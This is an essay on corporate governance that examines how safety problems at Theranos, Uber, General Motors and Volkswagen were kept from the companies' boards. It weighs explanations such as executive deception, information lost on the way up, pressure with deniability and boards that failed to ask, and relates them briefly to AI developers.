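# How safety problems are kept from company boards: Theranos, General Motors, Volkswagen and Uber, and what they predict for AI developers

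## How a safety problem should reach the board, and four explanations of why it does not

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and answers to the shareholders for how executives run the business. Part of its job is to oversee risk, including the risk that a product will hurt somebody. In several well-known scandals, the directors learned of a serious danger months or years after employees had found it, and some first learned of it from a newspaper. Four of these cases left long public records: the blood-testing start-up Theranos, the ride-hailing company Uber, and the carmakers General Motors (GM) and Volkswagen.

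People who have studied such cases disagree about why safety problems fail to reach the board. Some hold that executives deceive their boards. Others think that warnings get lost in large organisations, that leaders apply pressure and deliberately avoid hearing the results, or that directors fail to ask. The disagreement matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence, whose directors also depend on specialists to tell them what a product can do. For instance, a confidential line from staff to directors might get warnings past a dishonest chief executive, but it would not help if no employee had understood the danger.

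### What directors do and what they can see

In the United States, Britain and many other countries, a company has a single board made up of one or more executives and a larger number of outsiders. Most of the outsiders are independent directors, meaning that they have no material tie to the company or its chief executive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the board's functions in its 2023 principles of corporate governance: guiding strategy, choosing the top executives and replacing them when necessary, setting their pay, and making sure that the company has working systems for managing risk and obeying the law. The outsiders do not run the company themselves, but read papers that executives have prepared and question the executives who present them.

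Directors also work part-time. NACD, the American association of company directors, found in a 2025 survey that independent directors spend more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from less than 250 a decade earlier. Spencer Stuart (2024), a firm that recruits executives and directors, found lower averages of 242 hours at public companies and 148 at private ones. The private figure is less than three hours a week. Theranos and Uber were both private when their problems arose.

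Sharpe (2013) argues in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* that outside directors rely almost exclusively on the chief executive for information about the company. She divides the problem into access, accuracy and assimilation. Access is poor because the chief executive is often the only source, and because most of the information describes past performance, so directors learn of problems late. Accuracy suffers because the chief executive's biases affect the material, intentionally or not. Assimilation fails when directors have to work out what a figure implies but meet only a few times a year and may not know the industry.

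Reformers have often proposed that someone other than the chief executive should chair the board. Sharpe doubts that this helps, since an outside chair depends on the same source of information as everyone else. Her example is Howard Schultz of Starbucks, who gave up the chief executive's job in 2000, stayed on as chairman and missed the company's strategic mistakes. "I should have known more," he said afterwards. She also cites studies that find little or no link between a separate chair and a company's performance. Neither the example nor the studies concern safety, so they support her argument about information only indirectly. Independence alone may also fail to bring bad news to the board because a chief executive who expects a stern board to act on what it hears has a motive to tell it less.

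Volkswagen has a different structure because German law gives a large company two boards, and nobody may sit on both (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, *The Governance System of Germany*, 2026). The management board consists of the executives who run the firm. The supervisory board appoints them, sets their pay and can dismiss them, which makes it the counterpart of an American board of directors. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, representatives of the workforce and the unions hold half its seats. Supervisory boards average 15 members at the companies in Germany's main share index, compared with 10.7 for boards at large American companies.

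This arrangement keeps executives off the body that judges them, so that body lacks the people who know most. The German Corporate Governance Code addresses this by giving each board a duty. The management board must report regularly, promptly and comprehensively on subjects including risk and compliance, and the supervisory board "must itself ensure that it obtains sufficient information". News of a major event goes from the chair of the management board to the chair of the supervisory board, who then tells the other members, so either chair can delay it. Employee representatives could in principle bring news from the factory without going through the chairs, but they might not learn of a secret kept among a few software developers either.

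### The route of a warning

To see how a safety problem normally reaches the board, suppose an engineer at a carmaker tests a new brake controller 200 times and it fails in three tests.

She reports this to her manager, who has to decide what kind of problem it is. His decision matters because large companies usually have escalation thresholds, which are rules that require a problem of a given size or kind to go to the next level. If he classes three brake failures as a safety defect, they will be escalated, but if he classes them as a complaint about the feel of the pedal, they can stay in his department for years. He may relabel them honestly, because he may believe that the pedal is at fault.

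The report goes from the manager to the head of engineering, often through a committee from several departments. At about this point, the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, may hear of the problem because customers sue or a regulator writes. Internal audit, the employees who check whether the company's controls work, may find it in a review. Both offices are important because they offer a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. The OECD recommends that internal auditors have direct access to the board, and that a general counsel who oversees controls have similar access.

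It also recommends that the audit committee or a similar body offer a confidential contact point for employees who want to report unethical or illegal behaviour that might also compromise the financial statements. Because of that last condition, an engineer with three failed brake tests could easily conclude that the contact point was not meant for them.

The lawyers' route can also fail. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, noted in an article on GM's faulty ignition switch that GM had separate groups of lawyers for safety and for product liability suits. GM attorneys began to see claims relating to the switch in early 2006, but the directors did not hear about it until eight years later.

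The chief executive normally decides what to take to the board. A serious matter usually goes first to a committee, a few directors who examine one subject closely, and then to the full board, which remains responsible for the decision. The right committee is not always obvious. Nearly all boards have an audit committee, but its core work is the accounts, and risk committees are common mainly in finance. GM's board set up a risk committee in 2010, along with a chief risk officer, then abolished the post about a year later and the committee in 2012, according to *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts* on the law blog The Race to the Bottom. The audit committee took over the risk committee's work.

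Somebody shortens the message at every stage. A forty-page test report becomes a paragraph in the manager's summary, then a line in a quarterly review, then perhaps a yellow square on a slide. Directors need these summaries, since nobody can read every test result in a car company, but whoever shortens the report also decides whether to mention the danger.

### From a lie to a question nobody asked

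Upward concealment means any process, deliberate or not, that keeps a problem known lower in a company from reaching the people above. Withholding is the deliberate kind. The brake controller can illustrate the range of these processes.

The chief executive lies if she tells the board that the controller passed every test. She tells a half-truth if she reports, correctly, that it passed the regulator's certification test but leaves out the later failures. She omits the problem if she knows about the failures and does not mention the brakes at all. She delays if she tells the directors only after the company has finished selling new shares.

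Alternatively, she may not know about the problem, because her subordinates have filtered the news. The engineer wrote "failed", her manager changed it to "intermittent anomaly", and the head of engineering listed it as an open item that was on schedule. Filtering is withholding if the manager or the head of engineering meant to mislead, but both may just have been tactful and optimistic. Finally, perhaps no director ever asked about brakes and no rule required anyone to bring them up.

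Several of these look the same from the boardroom. A director who hears nothing about a brake problem cannot tell whether the chief executive is hiding it, does not know about it, or was waiting to be asked. Investigators can tell the difference only afterwards, when they get the files. They can identify a lie by comparing what was said with the facts, but to prove a deliberate omission they need evidence that the speaker knew. Dates reveal a delay, and filtering leaves a series of drafts, each milder than the one before.

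### Four explanations and the evidence each predicts

**Deception.** Prosecutors tend to favour this explanation, as do directors who later testify that executives misled them. In their account, the executives understood the problem and hid it because they would have lost their money, their jobs or the company if the truth had come out. If they are right, the files should contain proof that the executives had the bad news, such as test results in their inboxes, and board papers from the same weeks that gave a rosier version. There should also be signs of concealment, such as altered documents, payments for silence or threats against staff who talked. The executives would probably have misled investors and regulators in the same way. Evidence that the executives believed what they told the board would count heavily against deception.

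**Loss on the way up.** The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, uses the term structural secrecy for the way divided work and formal reporting hide a danger without anyone intending it. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM's board hired to investigate the ignition switch, gave the US Senate a similar account in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014). He testified that engineers knew the switch could cut the engine on the road but did not see this as a safety issue, because they had not understood that the airbags would fail too. If this explanation is right, information about the problem should be spread across departments, with no sign that anyone senior had put it together. Internal messages should show people arguing in good faith about cost or inconvenience, and executives should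 be as surprised as the directors. A lie by one junior employee would not refute the explanation, but evidence that a senior manager understood the whole problem and stopped it from going further would.

**Pressure with deniability.** Critics of company investigations often suspect something between deception and accident. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Valukas report "absolves upper management, denies deliberate wrongdoing, and dismisses corporate culpability". On this view, leaders set targets that staff cannot meet honestly and punish those who bring bad news, which lets them say, truthfully or at least plausibly, that nobody told them. Documents would then be missing, but they would also be missing if bad news were lost on the way up, so investigators have to look for a pattern in what is missing. If this explanation were right, good news would go up in writing and bad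 news by word of mouth. Managers would tell staff not to put things in email, leaders would receive broad hints and ask nothing further, and the careers of employees who had objected would stall. Much of this evidence can come only from witnesses, many of whom have reason to shift blame upwards.

**Boards that do not ask.** Shareholders who sue directors blame the board. GM's shareholders accused its board of "sticking its head in the sand" and complained that the directors had not known about the switch. The judge, Glasscock (2015), in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*, took their well-pleaded facts as true, as the law required at that stage, but dismissed the suit because they had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. If this explanation is right, the board's own papers should show agendas without safety on them, no committee in charge of safety, and no rule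 that serious defects must be reported to the directors. Valukas reported the last two at GM. Deadline Detroit's *GM Board Seen as AWOL on Vehicle Safety Issues*, which summarises interviews by *The New York Times*, adds that the board rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of quality.

Minutes that record no questions about a safety problem prove less than they seem to, however, because directors will also have asked few questions if an executive deceived them or a warning never reached them. One has to judge whether a plain question, such as which known defects could kill somebody, would have brought an honest and informed answer. If so, the board's failure to ask did real damage. If the executives would have lied or did not know, asking might have changed little, although a persistent board could have sent someone to find out.

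More than one explanation can apply to the same company, and two may well apply to GM. The sources also have their own interests. Valukas's firm had worked for GM before, which the shareholders cited when they criticized his report, and prosecutors present the evidence that supports their charges.

### The four main cases

Uber's data breach and Volkswagen's emissions cheating belong with safety problems because they exposed people outside the companies to misuse of their personal data and to dirtier air, harms those people could not see. Inside each company, the problem also resembled a product defect, because technical staff knew about it first and the law required the company to report it.

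For Volkswagen, the table draws on the company's *Annual Report 2025*, which gives Volkswagen's own position in continuing litigation. The report dates the management board's knowledge to the summer of 2015 and gives no date for the supervisory board's.

| Company | Problem | Who knew first | When the board learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | Laboratory staff | Mostly from press reports in October 2015; one director had heard earlier from his grandson, an employee | *The Wall Street Journal*, with help from former employees |
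| Uber | Hackers copied data on 57 million riders and drivers in 2016 | The chief security officer and his team | 2017, about a year after the breach | Uber, under a new chief executive, in November 2017 |
| General Motors | An ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags | The engineer who approved the switch | February 2014 | An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer, in 2013 |
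| Volkswagen | Engine software that defeated emissions tests | Engine developers, from 2006 | No later than 18 September 2015, when US regulators went public | Outside researchers, whose study appeared in May 2014, and then US regulators |

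## Deliberate deception by executives: Theranos

Of the four companies, Theranos is the best evidence that boards stay uninformed because executives lie to them. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 after leaving college in her second year, and promised to run the full range of laboratory blood tests on a few drops from a pricked finger. She was chief executive and chairman. From 2009 she ran the company with its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who was also her romantic partner. Investors once valued Theranos at $9 billion.

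Theranos began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. For about two years, directors believed that a machine Theranos had invented was running the tests, but other manufacturers' machines were running most of them.

### What the analyser could do

Theranos tested patients' blood on only one device of its own, a small analyser called the Edison. In *USA v. Holmes*, the appeal ruling that upheld the criminal convictions, Judge Nguyen (2025) recorded that the company developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only twelve of them on the Edison. The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, alleged in a civil complaint that Theranos offered more than 200 tests and ran 50 to 60 of them on commercial analysers that its engineers had modified to accept finger-prick samples. For the remaining hundred or more, the SEC said, the company used the same standard equipment as other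 laboratories or sent the blood elsewhere. Holmes settled the complaint without admitting or denying the allegations.

According to the complaint, Theranos used the commercial machines as a fallback. It had promised Walgreens a newer device, the miniLab, which was supposed to perform many kinds of test. As the launch approached, Holmes realised that the miniLab would not be ready. The older Edison could do only one kind of test on one sample at a time, so in July 2013 she and Balwani asked the engineers to modify the commercial machines.

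They also hid the change. That summer, Walgreens executives gave blood in a room where Theranos devices were on display, and staff tested some of it out of sight on other companies' machines. Employees testified that during demonstrations for important guests, the Theranos device ran a "null protocol", which only made it appear to be working.

Even the twelve Edison tests were unreliable. Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from college, ran quality controls, in which she tested a sample of known concentration to check whether the machine gave the right answer. She testified that about one check in four failed. Regulations require laboratories to take proficiency tests, which are meant to be a neutral check on accuracy. Mark Pandori, one of the laboratory directors, said that Theranos took them on other makers' machines while it tested patients on its own, so good scores were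 not evidence that the Edison was accurate.

Some patients received alarming false results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), in which prosecutors summarise the trial record, describes a woman whose results indicated a miscarriage when she was carrying a healthy baby, and another whom Theranos wrongly told she had HIV.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories, inspected Theranos without warning in September 2015. In a 121-page report sent in January 2016, the agency cited deficiencies that put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and noted that the laboratory had kept issuing results after failed quality checks. A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, then reviewed the data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that every result from the Edison might be wrong. In March 2016, Theranos voided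 all of these results, between 50,000 and 60,000 in total.

### What the directors heard

James Mattis, a retired Marine general who served on the board from 2013 to 2016 and then became US defence secretary, testified at Holmes's trial in September 2021. He had met her in 2011, while commanding American forces in the Middle East, and thought a portable analyser could help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. He wanted a pilot project, but it never took place.

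Holmes invited James Mattis to join the board after he left the military. He told the court that he was "not a medical person" and that she wanted his advice on leadership and building teams. CBS News' *Former U.S. Secretary of Defense testifies in court to being duped* reported that he invested $85,000 of his savings to have some "skin in the game". The company paid him $150,000 a year, although he testified that he had offered to serve for nothing. KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* reported that he also received 500,000 stock options, and put his investment at $84,000.

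Mattis's first board meeting was in October 2013, a month after the Walgreens launch. Holmes presented 89 pages of slides, including one titled "Validation of Theranos". Mattis left believing that the company offered about 2,000 tests and performed them on its own analysers, according to KEYT's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*. Holmes also told the directors that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" the technology. This impressed Mattis because it meant he did not have to rely on her word alone.

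Much of the validation was false or meant little. Holmes admitted at trial that she had put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports that Theranos had written, and she had been sending those reports to business partners since 2010. Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable" and had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. One slide quoted Johns Hopkins Medicine as calling the technology "novel and sound". The quotation may have been accurate, but it left out what prosecutors later pointed out and a director most needed to know, which was that Johns Hopkins had relied on information from Theranos and had never validated the device.

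A prosecutor asked Mattis whether he had known at that meeting that Theranos was using other companies' analysers. He replied, "That would have tempered my enthusiasm significantly." Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos* reported that he had taken it on Holmes's "good faith" that the Theranos machines could do a great deal.

News reports of his testimony do not give the exact date he learned of the other machines, but his doubts began after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the machines in October 2015. At first he thought an "aggressive reporter" had misrepresented the company, according to the George Herald (2021). He gradually lost faith as Theranos failed to produce credible outside tests, and he could not tell the court when he had stopped believing Holmes.

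Mattis has an obvious reason to present himself as a victim, since the alternative is that he was careless. But the slides don't depend on his memory, and the dates closely fit deception. Holmes had ordered changes to the commercial machines in July and misled Walgreens executives about them in August. According to prosecutors, by the launch in September several scientists had resigned over the plan to use Theranos's device, and the company had not validated a single test for patients on any version of it, but the directors heard the opposite in October.

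Holmes also had a motive. In November 2013, Balwani told her that Theranos had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week, so its money would last perhaps two months.

Holmes's defence was that she sincerely believed in the invention and had failed, which may well be partly true. When Das told her in 2016 that the Edison had apparently never worked properly, she blamed poor laboratory practice instead of the device, and she may have believed that. But believing that the device would eventually work cannot explain pretending to guests that it was already testing their blood.

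### How Holmes kept the board in the dark

Theranos was an extreme case of Sharpe's point that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information. The SEC alleged that the company had no senior managers other than Holmes and Balwani. Balwani managed personnel and operations, while Holmes dealt with the board. A laboratory worker's complaint therefore went to one or both of the people hiding the problem, and there was no finance chief or head of research at board meetings who might have revealed it by accident.

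The directors were poorly placed to notice what was missing. They included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, the retired admiral Gary Roughead and the former Wells Fargo chief executive Richard Kovacevich. Two directors were doctors, the former heart surgeon and senator Bill Frist and the epidemiologist William Foege, but neither specialised in laboratory testing. The directors' fame also gave the company credibility with investors, who could reasonably assume that such people had checked.

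In early 2014, Holmes persuaded the board and shareholders to create a class of shares, reserved for her, that carried 100 votes each. Shareholders had only a few days to consider the change. Because she owned slightly more than half the company's shares, it gave her over 99 per cent of the votes and the power to replace the directors.

Theranos was secretive internally too. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes how Holmes kept teams from discussing their work with one another, so few employees could judge the whole system. A laboratory technician testified in an investor's lawsuit that "we were constantly hiding things from all sorts of people", including regulators and suppliers, according to BenefitsPRO (2017). Filings in the same suit alleged that Theranos had bought commercial laboratory equipment through shell companies,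 as Morris (2017) reported in *Fortune*.

Theranos showed visitors different equipment depending on what it wanted them to believe. Prosecutors wrote that in 2013 Holmes had regulators taken along a route that included only the commercial machines. When Mattis visited headquarters that year, he saw the Theranos analyser and none of the commercial ones, according to MassDevice. This is hard to explain as structural secrecy, which is unintended, because somebody had to plan the routes.

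Staff who objected usually left. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at the time of the launch, repeatedly took his concerns about patient tests to Holmes and Balwani. He resigned in November 2014, saying he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Holmes's lawyers later challenged his competence and produced evidence that managers had tried to fix problems. But Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in total.

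When Carreyrou began investigating in 2015, Holmes and Balwani worked out that Rosendorff, Cheung and another former employee, Tyler Shultz, were among his sources, and Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. She admitted at trial she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

### What the juries decided

Holmes and Balwani stood trial separately on the same twelve charges of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors dropped one charge concerning a patient during Holmes's trial. In January 2022, the jury convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them. It acquitted her of the remaining charges concerning patients and could not agree on three further charges concerning investors. Later that year, a different jury convicted Balwani of all twelve charges, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and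 Balwani to 155.

| Charges | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against investors (six counts) | Guilty on three, no verdict on three | Guilty on all six |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against patients (four counts) | Not guilty on three, one dropped | Guilty on all four |

Juries do not give reasons, but some of the difference may be because Balwani oversaw the patient laboratory and prosecutors had evidence linking him to the delivery of false results. The verdicts also came from separate trials. Holmes's acquittals mean that no court has found her guilty of deceiving the people whom the tests endangered.

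No charge or verdict concerned lies to the board. The investment fund Partner Fund Management alleged in a lawsuit that Theranos misled its directors about its testing (Engadget, *Court documents reveal more shady dealings by Theranos*, 2017), but the parties settled. The claim that Holmes deceived her directors therefore rests on their testimony and the company's documents. The convictions support it indirectly, because they show that she told investors similar lies in the same period.

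In its 2025 ruling, the appeals court called the achievements Holmes and Balwani had advertised "half-truths and outright lies". It agreed with the defendants that some of the former employees' testimony should have come only from qualified experts, but held that this had not affected the verdicts. An amended opinion of December 2025, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Balwani's petition to the Supreme Court, left the convictions and sentences in place. The Supreme Court then declined to hear Balwani's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

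Holmes has asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, January 2026). She has reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

### The warnings that reached directors

If deception were the whole explanation, the directors would have had no warning until October 2015. In fact, several warnings got past Holmes.

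Carreyrou reports that in 2008, when the board had different members, the head of sales and the general counsel told a director that Holmes's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but when they called her in to tell her, she talked them out of it over about two hours. She dismissed both executives soon afterwards. The warning was about money rather than the safety of the tests, but it reached the board by the route that reformers recommend. Holmes did not yet have 100 votes a share, so these directors could have acted on the warning much more easily than their successors.

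Before he became a director, Mattis heard that a regulatory expert at the Defense Department had contacted the Food and Drug Administration about Theranos. Holmes asked him to help get the regulators' information "corrected". He forwarded her message to military officials and asked why the device was not yet in use, according to Fortune. He appears to have treated the expert's query as a bureaucratic delay.

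The most direct warning came from Tyler Shultz, who worked in the laboratory and was the grandson of director George Shultz. He complained to Holmes in early 2014 about the laboratory's quality controls. Carreyrou recounts that he also told his grandfather, who sided with Holmes. When Tyler visited his grandfather in 2015 to talk about the company, Theranos's lawyers were waiting in the house. Holmes conceded at trial that the federal inspection had vindicated the quality concerns that Tyler and Cheung had raised.

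Holmes's deception partly explains George Shultz's reaction, because she was reassuring him at the same time. But he also had a first-hand account from someone with no evident reason to invent it, and he could have asked to see the failed checks.

The directors' response to the newspaper is harder to excuse. In depositions in March 2017, Shultz and Roughead said they had believed Theranos used its own technology for every test and had not looked into the matter after the press raised it (Axios, 2017). One of them explained, "It didn't occur to me" (California Healthline, *Former Theranos Directors Did Not Follow Up On Public Allegations*). By then, seventeen months after the article, the company had still not commissioned an outside investigation.

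After the article appeared, Kovacevich wrote to Holmes and the rest of the board to ask whether Theranos was running its blood tests on the Edison. Holmes replied that the company was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework". She did not say in her reply that Theranos had stopped using the device altogether by July 2015.

This exchange supports the deception explanation better than anything else in the directors' own dealings with Holmes, because she evaded a director's plain question. It also shows the explanation's limits, because the evasion was itself a warning sign and any director could have insisted on a yes or a no. Deception explains well what the board did not know before October 2015, but it explains much less well how little the board did afterwards.

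### Whether experts would have caught it

Critics of the board often assume that a few laboratory scientists on it would have exposed the fraud. The experience of outsiders who examined Theranos partly supports this. By 2008, Pfizer's specialists distrusted Theranos's claims. Another drug company, Schering-Plough, was dissatisfied with its Theranos report and found Holmes "cagey". Scientists on the board would probably have asked similar questions, and might have called Pfizer.

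Theranos also deceived other experienced buyers. Safeway's former chief executive testified that the supermarket chain spent at least 100 hours investigating the technology before signing a contract in 2010 (Mashayekhi, 2021, *What we've learned so far from the trial of Theranos' Elizabeth Holmes*). Holmes's lawyers stressed that Safeway and Walgreens had consulted experts at leading medical institutions. Partner Fund Management, which invested through a specialist healthcare fund, sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions to remove any ambiguity about what the technology could do. They told the fund that the technology had no limitations.

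Access seems to have mattered more than expertise. Cheung had just left college, but she could see the machines fail. The federal inspectors had the training and the legal power to examine the laboratory's records, and they found serious faults within months. Safeway, Walgreens and the investors depended largely on documents and demonstrations that Holmes controlled. She would also have controlled what an expert director saw.

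An expert, however, would have known what to demand. A laboratory scientist on the board could have asked for the quality-control records and for a comparison of the Edison with a standard machine on the same samples, and a refusal would have been a warning sign. Judging by the outsiders' record, I would guess that such a director had a good chance of discovering the problem if Holmes let them talk to the laboratory staff alone. But after early 2014, the director could not have removed Holmes, because her votes decided who sat on the board.

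## Founder control over the board: Uber

Holmes deceived her directors, and after 2014 she could also replace them. A second version of the deception explanation relies mainly on that power. An ordinary chief executive who hides a serious problem risks dismissal when it comes out. Founder control, meaning votes or appointment rights that let a founder outvote or replace directors, reduces that risk. A founder with this control can decide more freely what the board sees, and directors who owe the founder their seats have less reason to ask for more information.

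Uber is a useful test because its co-founder Travis Kalanick, who became chief executive in 2010, had only some of the power that Holmes had at Theranos. In June 2016, he gained the right to fill three board seats. Five months later, hackers told Uber that they had copied its database, and the company paid them to keep quiet. Investors forced Kalanick out in June 2017, and his successor made the theft public that November.

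### Who chose Uber's directors

Much of the public record on Uber's board in this period comes from Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), which opened a lawsuit against Kalanick and gives only one side's account. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, first invested in Uber in 2011, and its partner Bill Gurley sat on the board. The complaint's figures for board seats are more reliable than its accusations, because Benchmark attached the relevant parts of Uber's charter and the shareholders' voting agreement.

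| Who chose the directors | Seats before June 2016 | Seats after |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| Two other investors, TPG and Expa-1 | 2 | 2 |
| Seat reserved for the chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Holders of most of the Class B shares | 4 | 4 |
| Kalanick alone | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Benchmark wrote that Kalanick and his allies controlled most of the Class B shares. If so, his side could already fill five of the eight seats, including his own, although one of the five had to go to an independent director. The change added three seats that Kalanick alone could fill, which raised his side's total to eight of eleven. He still needed allies to fill the older Class B seats, because he had only about 16 per cent of the votes, less than Benchmark's 20 per cent.

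An Uber officer sent the amendments to directors and large investors around 23 May 2016, and Benchmark signed them about nine days later. Gurley also approved them as a director. The complaint does not mention him or his firm asking why the chief executive wanted three more seats.

### How a theft became a bounty

Uber had lost data before. In September 2014, it discovered that someone had accidentally published a digital key on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An outsider had used the key to open Uber files, stored on Amazon's servers, that contained the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber notified the drivers and the authorities, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating its security. Uber admitted these facts, and most of the basic facts about the later theft, in the *Non-Prosecution Agreement*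 it signed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in July 2022 to avoid charges.

In April 2015, Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, as its first chief security officer. On 4 November 2016, he testified under oath to the FTC about the earlier breach and how Uber encrypted its data. Ten days later, a stranger emailed him and claimed to have copied Uber's database.

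Sullivan's team confirmed the claim within about a day. The hackers had used stolen login details to enter Uber's private GitHub account, found another Amazon key in the code there and downloaded the files. One of them testified at Sullivan's trial that they took the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 57 million users, along with 600,000 driver's licence numbers, according to the law firm Sidley's *White Collar* (2022).

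The team shut the hackers out within hours but still had to decide whom to tell. The FTC had demanded details of any breach from January 2014 until Uber finished answering its questions, which clearly included the new theft. The theft was also embarrassing because it closely resembled the breach Sullivan had just testified about. He and his team knew that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions", according to *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction.

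They chose to treat the theft as a bug bounty. Many companies run bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who report security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its programme in December 2016. In return, it wanted them to delete the data and sign non-disclosure agreements stating that they had not taken any, which both sides knew was false. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms. After Uber traced them in January 2017, they signed again in their real names, and the agreements still contained the false statement.

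The payment looked unusual for a bounty. In an affidavit filed with *Summons in a Criminal Case* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020), an FBI agent alleged that the programme's terms did not allow rewards for people who had taken users' personal data, and that this was by far the largest bounty Uber had ever paid. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sullivan's own lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), wrote that the programme paid just over $345,000 for more than 160 flaws in its first 100 public days. That averages roughly $2,000 a flaw, so the hackers received about fifty times the usual amount.

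This was relabelling, as in the brake example. It hid the theft from outsiders and changed which rule applied inside Uber. The company had to report breaches to the FTC, but it did not normally report bounties to anyone. Sullivan's lawyers argued in his defence that Uber had never told the FTC about earlier bounties and that the FTC had never asked about the programme.

Sullivan also argued that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so he had no crime to report. The appeals court disagreed, because under the law the hackers needed permission at the moment of entry. It added that an agreement meant to make the access lawful would have accurately described what the hackers did.

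Sullivan's lawyers had a better argument about the payment itself, writing that his team had documented the incident meticulously and that nobody had spread the stolen data. At sentencing, the trial judge called the bounty "a very successful effort" and said that the payment and the agreements had helped to solve the problem. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) replies that the judge had only observed that Sullivan's obstruction had worked. It quotes the judge as saying that people who saw the case as one of judgment calls "do not understand what happened in this case". Both sides may be partly right. Paying the hackers could well have protected millions of people from having their details sold, but protecting them did not require a false contract or silence towards the FTC.

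In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025). The case ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to the Court's *Order List* (2026).

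### Who knew, and who did not

Kalanick knew about the theft almost from the start. Sullivan quickly told him that he had "something sensitive" to discuss, and prosecutors quoted a text message in which Kalanick wanted to know what the hacker had and whether Uber could truly treat this as a bounty case. He added that "resources can be flexible in order to put this to bed", according to WGBH's *Former Uber Executive Charged With Paying Hush Money To Conceal Massive Breach* (2020). The message shows that he was willing to spend money to end the matter, but not that he knew the agreements would contain a false statement, and his question about the bounty programme may have been sincere.

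Swaminathan and colleagues wrote that Kalanick approved the payment. They had an obvious reason to say so, since it made their client look less like a rogue employee. But the FBI affidavit alleged that Kalanick and Sullivan were the only members of top management who knew the details at the time, including the theft of licence numbers. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick over the breach, and no court has ruled on whether he did anything wrong.

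The loss of information on its way up the company is a poor explanation for what happened next. According to Sullivan's lawyers, 31 other employees knew about the incident as it unfolded, including Kalanick and two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC case. The affidavit alleged that Sullivan had told none of the lawyers working on that case. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, a large group had the important facts. The response team also kept a shared log of its work, so nobody had to piece the danger together from scattered reports. The log included an instruction to control the information tightly.

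The general counsel could have informed the board without going through Kalanick, but Sullivan never told the general counsel about the payment and agreements, and he falsely told other employees that he had. Sullivan was a deputy general counsel by then, so his colleagues had little reason to doubt that the legal department knew. On appeal, he argued that he could not have caused Uber to stay silent because he had informed the chief executive. McKeown rejected this argument in a footnote as unsupported by law.

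Kalanick was a director as well as chief executive, so one member of the board knew about the breach. The best evidence that the other directors did not know is that Benchmark's August 2017 lawsuit does not mention it. The suit described at length what Benchmark believed Kalanick had hidden from the board, and a secret payment to hackers would have been one of its best examples. Benchmark might have left the breach out if its own director had known and kept quiet, but it is much more likely that he had never heard of it.

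The Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement* says that Uber accepted responsibility for the acts of its "officers, directors, employees, and agents" in concealing the breach. The phrase is a standard legal formula for a company's liability and does not mean that the directors took part.

### What the new chief executive was told

Uber named Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive in August 2017. He had no part in the payment and no reason to protect the people who had made it, so an honest briefing would probably have ended the secrecy. According to the Department of Justice, Sullivan had his team prepare a summary, then edited it before briefing Khosrowshahi by email that September. He falsely told Khosrowshahi that the hackers had not downloaded any data, misstated when Uber had paid them, and left out how much it had paid and the scale of the theft.

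Swaminathan and colleagues wrote that after Uber hired Khosrowshahi, it began an internal investigation into Kalanick that "incidentally revealed" the payment. They did not say whether the directors had ordered the investigation. Khosrowshahi fired Sullivan, and in November 2017 Uber told the public and the FTC what had happened. The company later paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

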